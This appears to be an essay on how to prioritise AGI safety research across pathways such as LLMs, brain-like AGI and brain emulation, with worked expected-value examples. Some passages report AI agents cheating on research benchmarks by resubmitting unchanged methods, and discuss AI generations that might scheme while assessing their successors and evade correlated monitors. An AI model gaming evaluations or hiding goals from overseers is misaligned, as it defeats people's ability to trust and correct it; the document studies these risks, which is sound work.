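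One experiment resembles the way AI systems might align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only ten chosen problems, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

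Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. The agents did little to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for more capable systems that do more to avoid it.

All of these experiments were on LLMs. The agents had benchmarks to optimise, and they mostly chose methods that dominated the published literature. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in a single test run, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, down from 29.4%. Brain-like AGI safety has a much smaller literature and no comparable benchmarks, so the same agents would probably do worse on it.

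### Letting the first systems handle the rest

Some people conclude from such results that researchers should align the first capable systems and let those systems deal with later ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a version of this plan in which each generation of AI works with people to estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers release the new generation, which helps to assess the one after it. A planner who trusts this process could put nearly all her present effort into prosaic safety.

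The plan assumes that the first generation isn't scheming, and that each step is small enough for the existing generation to manage. A change of pathway could make the second assumption false. The first brain-like AGI might be only slightly more capable than the LLM that invented it but get its motives from a new reward function, in which case evidence about LLMs would do little to predict those motives.

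Bowkis and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no AI sabotages it. Many alignment questions have no clear test of success, and people often judge the answers badly. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The agents' evidence may also be less independent than it looks, because the agents share training data and parameters. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. All three will miss it only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they have exactly the same blind spot.

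Human review would give people more time to find such errors, but it also slows development. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself moving toward AI doing much more of the work while people keep control of its direction, and that human code review is already the bottleneck at the company. A company under pressure to move faster might cut back on the review that makes this plan safer.

### Preparing before the change

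The opposite conclusion is that people should prepare for later pathways now, because the next kind of AI may follow the first too quickly for them to prepare in between. This assumes that AI will speed up capability research more than safety research, and that people can do useful work before they know the design. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect the first. Developers can score a model's abilities quickly, but they can't safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

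Early work could still be wasteful if automated researchers will soon redo it. Suppose that before brain-like AGI arrives, people will complete 30 researcher-years of work on its safety, and automated researchers will either add the equivalent of 10,000 more or come too late to add any. With logarithmic returns, one more human researcher-year is worth about 1/30 if the automated researchers are too late and about 1/10,000 if they aren't. A planner who thinks there is a 20% chance they will be too late should value present work at about a fifth of what it would be worth without automation. If they were certain to arrive in time, its value would instead fall about 300-fold.

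Some preparation would be useful whether or not automated researchers arrive in time. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for methods. For brain-like AGI, researchers could build test environments for reward functions now and publish why particular functions fail. Automated researchers would then have a literature to read and something to optimise, and if they came too late, people would already have made some progress.

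### Signs that should change the schedule

If Cunningham and colleagues' estimate rises from 9% towards 15%, planners should expect pathways that AI could help invent to arrive sooner. Improving the estimate would require companies to publish more data, such as how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

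She should also compare the pace of capability and safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for whether automation speeds up one more than the other, and whether human oversight keeps up. If safety research falls behind, she has more reason to prepare now. If automated researchers start to solve reward-learning agents' safety problems without ready-made benchmarks, she could leave more of the work to them.

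For brain-like AGI, the most important sign would be an AI system that helps invent a learning algorithm with the features Byrnes describes. That should move the pathway's expected date earlier, even if scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly change. Better methods for training LLMs would be much weaker evidence for an earlier date.

The price of computing power may be another clue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that it would rise if algorithms improved rapidly relative to the supply of chips. Todd thought prices might be rising, but that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration. Higher demand from ordinary customers could also raise prices, so a planner should look for other evidence too.

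In March 2028, she can check whether OpenAI has met its target of building an automated AI researcher by then. If the company has missed it and people still have to intervene in most long tasks, she should allow more time before one pathway leads to another. If OpenAI has met it, she should find out whether the system can develop new approaches or only carry out projects that people have designed.

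A planner may not get a clear warning. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. She should therefore decide beforehand which results would make her move money or people. If it takes five years to train 100 researchers for brain-like AGI safety, she has to start before she is sure she will need them.

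## Allowing for research that changes which pathway is taken

Training 100 people in brain-like AGI safety would also make brain-like AGI a little more likely. Some of them would publish results that help other people build it, and some would take jobs at companies trying to build it. The calculations so far left this out by treating each pathway's weight as fixed, when it partly depends on what researchers study and what investors fund.

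### Choosing what to speed up

Differential technological development is the idea that people should speed up technologies that make the world safer and slow down dangerous ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

Byrnes applies the idea to the pathways because he thinks more than one is probably feasible and that researchers are already choosing between them, mostly unintentionally. Someone who works on whatever everyone else finds promising only moves the field slightly faster along the same path. To change the path, researchers first have to ask which kind of AGI people should want.

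Early safety findings can help to answer that. Suppose neuroscientists work out how the brain produces compassion. This would give people a reason to steer towards brain-like designs if programmers could give an AGI the same drive and the AGI couldn't switch it off, or to steer away if the AGI could easily get around it. Steering away would be easier before companies had spent billions on those designs. Byrnes doesn't claim to know which it will be, so his top priority is to accelerate research that helps people decide what other work to accelerate.

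Byrnes works through one case in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), which is about mapping the connections between neurons. He wants people to understand how the hypothalamus and brainstem calculate rewards, ideally long before they understand the learning algorithms of the cortex and a few other regions. Otherwise, programmers will have algorithms capable of AGI and may want to make them compassionate, but won't know how. He says neuroscience is going in the wrong order, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions. He also thinks those regions are easier to understand, since the cortex has much the same structure throughout.

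Better brain maps could help to reverse the order. The brain stores much of what it learns in its connections, so a map of the cortex would mostly show what one brain has learned and reveal the learning algorithm only indirectly. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and a map would show how each is wired. Researchers have traced few of these circuits, except where a disease gave them a reason to, as obesity did for the hunger circuits. *Mapping the brain for alignment*, published by the American think tank IFP, makes a similar case. It says existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality, and that these structures could give clues about how to design reward functions.

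### Safety work that brings the danger closer

Byrnes also applies this test to what he publishes. He thinks the details of how the neocortex learns would help people a lot in building AGI but only slightly in making it safe. He hopes they will be the last thing anyone discovers about the brain, and he writes about them as little as possible, though he admits he hasn't always done so. He doesn't expect this to slow anyone down, because practically everyone in computational neuroscience and machine learning is already looking for those details.

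A planner should therefore ask when somebody else would have found the same result. One more paper in a crowded field might bring a discovery forward by weeks, while a safety researcher who finds something nobody else is looking for might bring it forward by years.

RLHF, which Christiano helped to develop, is the best-known case of safety research that made AI more capable. In "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year, and the chatbot's success drew enormous investment into LLMs.

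Christiano defended the work in a 2023 post, "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research". He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, so developers could have made LLMs useful without it. If he is right, his research brought the investment forward by less than the comparison with GPT-3 suggests.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the much broader accusation that safety researchers who worked publicly on the building blocks of AGI have meaningfully accelerated AI without learning how to align it. It says those who avoided the building blocks also failed. It reasons that nobody can understand AGI well enough to align it without learning new things about how to build it, and that such knowledge tends to leak. The essay doesn't measure the acceleration, and its argument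 applies to some safety work much more than to the rest. For example, a better way to train agents from reward could make them more capable as well as safer, while a rule for isolating test computers is very unlikely to help anyone invent an algorithm.

### When the gain becomes a loss

To include these effects, a planner can compare projects by how much each one changes the overall chance that AGI goes well. That chance is the sum, over all pathways, of each pathway's weight times the chance that AGI goes well on that pathway.

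Suppose, with invented numbers, that brain-like AGI has a weight of 30% and a 50% chance of going well, while prosaic AGI has an 80% chance. A research project raises the 50% to 52%. The overall chance rises by 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 percentage points. But if the project also moves one point of probability from prosaic to brain-like AGI, it loses 0.01 × 30, or 0.3 points, which is half the benefit. In general,

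net gain = weight × improvement − probability moved × gap

where the gap is the difference between the two pathways' chances of going well. The project starts to do harm when it moves more than two points. (The exact figure is 2.1, because the project itself has narrowed the gap to 28 points.) The table shows how many points of probability a project can move before it cancels a two-point improvement.

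| Weight of the pathway studied | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 30 points | Gap of 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 12 | 4 | 2 |

When a pathway is unlikely, even a small increase in the chance that it is taken can outweigh the benefit of safety research on it. This weakens the earlier case for sending the next researcher to a neglected pathway. A fourth researcher in a field of three may do a lot for safety, but may also be the one who makes the pathway work.

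Whether the shift is a gain or a loss depends on which pathway is safer. A planner who thinks brain-like AGI is 30 points more likely to go well than prosaic AGI would count the same shift as a further gain of 0.3 points. Two planners who agree on every weight could therefore still disagree about whether to publish a result.

The formula ignores when AGI arrives, which matters more to Byrnes than which kind arrives first. In his post on connectomics, he said the possibility that slower progress on the cortex might let a different kind of AGI arrive first didn't push him much in either direction. He wanted slower progress mainly because it would leave more time for alignment research. Suppose each extra year before brain-like AGI adds one point to its chance of going well. A project that adds two points then does harm if it brings brain-like AGI forward by more than two years, whatever the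 pathway's weight, because the weight multiplies both the gain and the loss. If the project in the example both shifted one point of probability between pathways and brought brain-like AGI forward by one year, it would lose 0.3 points from each effect, which would cancel its benefit.

Nobody can measure a shift of one percentage point, so the calculation is more useful for ranking projects on the same pathway. If Byrnes is right about the brain, mapping the hypothalamus offers a large improvement and little acceleration, while working out how the cortex learns offers the reverse.

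### Trying for a copied brain

Whole brain emulation shows how an attempt to steer AI development toward a particular pathway could go wrong. Bostrom warned in his article for The Conversation that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI, which is only loosely based on the brain, before it produced even a distorted copy of a human mind.

*Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the online study guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his longer argument. People hope that an emulation would inherit human values and that they would know roughly what it could do. Bostrom replied that engineers might make an emulation good enough for paid work before they could make one faithful enough to keep human values, and that nobody knows how an emulation would behave once modified. People might also have to survive a second transition when emulations or humans built another kind of AI. He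 thought promoting emulation made more sense for someone pessimistic about humans solving the control problem and less worried about neuromorphic AI.

Suppose a large emulation programme has a 10% chance of producing emulations first, a 30% chance of producing neuromorphic AI first, and otherwise changes nothing. Suppose also that emulation has an 80% chance of going well, neuromorphic AI 40%, and whatever would have happened without the programme 55%. The programme then raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 percentage points through emulation and lowers it by 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points through neuromorphic AI, for a net loss of two points. To break even, it would have to be at least 60% as likely to produce emulations first as to produce neuromorphic AI first. If a second transition with its own 80% chance of going well always followed emulation, the chance of both going well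 would be only 64%, and the net loss would grow to 3.6 points.

According to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a spillover might be so likely because researchers will learn to imitate some parts of the brain long before they can imitate all of them, and AI companies can use those parts. The essay suggests that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would be quite bad, even though solving nearly all of it would be great. Engineers could use machine learning to fill in whatever they couldn't measure, but this would add non-human components to the copy. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then become less like one as its artificial learning rules took over. A secret project could in theory keep the partial results from AI companies, but the essay describes it as implausible that a project would stay secret all the way to emulation.

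Eth (2017) compared AGI built from the ground up, neuromorphic AGI and emulation, and discussed Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AGI is the least safe. In *The technological landscape affecting artificial general intelligence*, a summary of the paper, Eth argued that nanoscale neural probes could improve safety by favouring emulation over neuromorphic AGI. Copying a brain requires more detail than loosely imitating one, so finer measurements should help emulation more.

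But the same measurements can serve both purposes. According to the forum essay, a neuroscientist at Flourish, a company that builds brain-inspired AI, wants to collect data at several scales to help discover the brain's core algorithm. Byrnes answers that neuroscientists already have probably hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex, so more wiring data would add little to what they know about its learning algorithm. The essay accepts this argument "a little bit" for connectomics. Byrnes also doubts that a complete wiring map would be enough for emulation, because it leaves out, for example, gene expression and chemical signals outside the synapses. He thinks that with a map ready in advance, emulation might come close to a tie with other brain-like AGI, a much weaker hope than emulation arriving first.

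### Designs that people propose because they might be safer

Some researchers try to change which pathway is taken by inventing a safer design. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one, called Scientist AI, in "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025). One of its two main parts generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose someone asks whether a drug would damage a patient's liver. If one theory has a 70% probability and implies a 5% risk, and another has a 30% probability and implies a 55% risk, the system answers 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 55% = 20%. Its training rewards accurate explanations and gives it no reason to prefer that the drug be harmful or safe.

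Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to supervise other AI systems. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the software would block it if that probability was too high.

Guaranteed-Safe AI relies more on proof. In "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues proposed that a verifier check an AI's output against a safety specification and a mathematical model of the world. For an electricity grid, the model would describe how generators, power lines and demand behave, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per year. An AI would write a control program and a proof that the program keeps the risk within that limit. Operators wouldn't need to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and they would run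 only programs with valid proofs.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the model and the specification. Engineers can describe a grid fairly well, but nobody can write equations for how millions of people will react to a new business, or define harm completely. Guaranteed-Safe AI is therefore most promising for narrow technical tasks. An LLM could write the programs, so the approach would change how people use AI more than which kind of AGI they build.

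Both proposals have to compete with less cautious systems. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that act will beat those that only advise. A business loses time whenever a person has to read the advice and carry it out, and an agent can also learn faster because it chooses its own experiments. A Scientist AI would also be easy to convert into an agent, because someone could write a simple program that uses it to predict the result of each of a thousand possible actions and then carries out the most profitable one.

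Suppose that a safe design has a 90% chance of going well and its rival has a 50% chance, but that the safe design has only a 5% chance of being used. Developing the safe design then adds 0.05 × 40, or 2 percentage points, to the overall chance of going well. Raising its own chance of going well to 95% would add another 0.25 points, while making it fast enough to have a 15% chance of adoption would add 4. Researchers who want to influence which pathway is taken should therefore spend much of their time on performance, but that also makes the design more useful to anyone who converts it into an agent.

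A supervisor doesn't have to win this competition, because a company could use it alongside its own agents, though the company would have to accept delays and some wrongly blocked actions. RLHF spread without regulatory pressure because it made chatbots more useful, and a supervisor could spread the same way if it also caught mistakes that cost companies money. Bengio and colleagues could then reduce the danger of prosaic AGI without changing the weight given to that pathway.

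### The money behind other routes

Investors began to put large sums into alternatives to LLMs in 2026. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in the first half of the year, according to Tech.eu's *AI* (2026), a list of Europe's most-funded AI companies. It plans to build a "superlearner" that learns skills through reinforcement learning rather than from human data, much like the agents that Silver and Sutton proposed. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, raised $1 billion to develop world models. Flourish, which aims to build models that use far less power than LLMs, has raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026).

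By the earlier classification, all three companies are closest to the brain-like category, which therefore received about $2.6 billion. Other companies are harder to classify. Emulate, described in Dina's (2026) *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, works on world models and has nothing to do with emulating brains. A world model is only part of a brain-like AGI unless somebody connects it to a planner. Flapping Airplanes, named for the idea that AI should borrow from nature, raised $180 million in January and later another $1 billion, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. It is looking for ways to train models with less data and computing power, and the result could be either prosaic or brain-like.

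Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a much larger total from The Economist, which counted 29 new research companies that have raised $23 billion between them. A planner shouldn't treat this as money for alternatives to LLMs. It includes funding for Thinking Machines Lab, which offers customers a platform for fine-tuning AI models, and for Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $8 billion without saying much about its methods.

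The investment weakens Google DeepMind's argument that companies have little reason to look beyond current methods. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* (January 2026) reports that many leading researchers believe models like ChatGPT have hit a dead end, though the top AI companies dispute this. Investors don't have to agree with the sceptics to fund them. Flourish's valuation of $2.5 billion would make sense to someone who saw a 2% chance that it would be worth $125 billion. The $2.6 billion is only about 1% of the $222 billion that American AI start-ups raised in 2025. A planner should give the brain-like pathway somewhat more weight because of this money, but not treat it as a forecast.

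The money also makes safety researchers less likely to do harm by hastening brain-like AGI. When few people were trying to build it, one published insight might have made a real difference. A company with $500 million can hire its own neuroscientists, so the same insight is more likely to save it only a few months. The forum essay accepts a version of this argument if Flourish or another group has already found the brain's dangerous algorithms, but warns that until then an unusually talented outsider could still add something the company lacks.

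Safety funders have too little money to steer investment on this scale. The $40 million that Open Philanthropy offered for technical safety research in 2025 is 1.5% of what the three companies raised. Funders have a better chance of influencing what the companies build. Singh reports that fewer than 35% of the 29 new companies had released a commercial product, so many could still change their designs cheaply. Companies that train agents from reward will also need reward functions that the agents can't easily game, if only because customers won't pay for agents that cheat. This shared interest is limited, because a company may be satisfied once its agents stop cheating in ways that customers notice.

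Suppose brain-like AGI has a weight of 30%, a particular company has a 10% chance of being the one to build it, and a well-tested reward function would raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. If the company adopted the reward function, the overall chance would rise by 0.6 points, as much as in the first example. If the company has only a 10% chance of adopting it, the expected gain is 0.06 points. Researchers could improve those odds by taking jobs at the company, since these firms compete hard for a small number of experts. But a safety researcher who joins may spend much of their time making the product work, and the planner should count that time as capability research.
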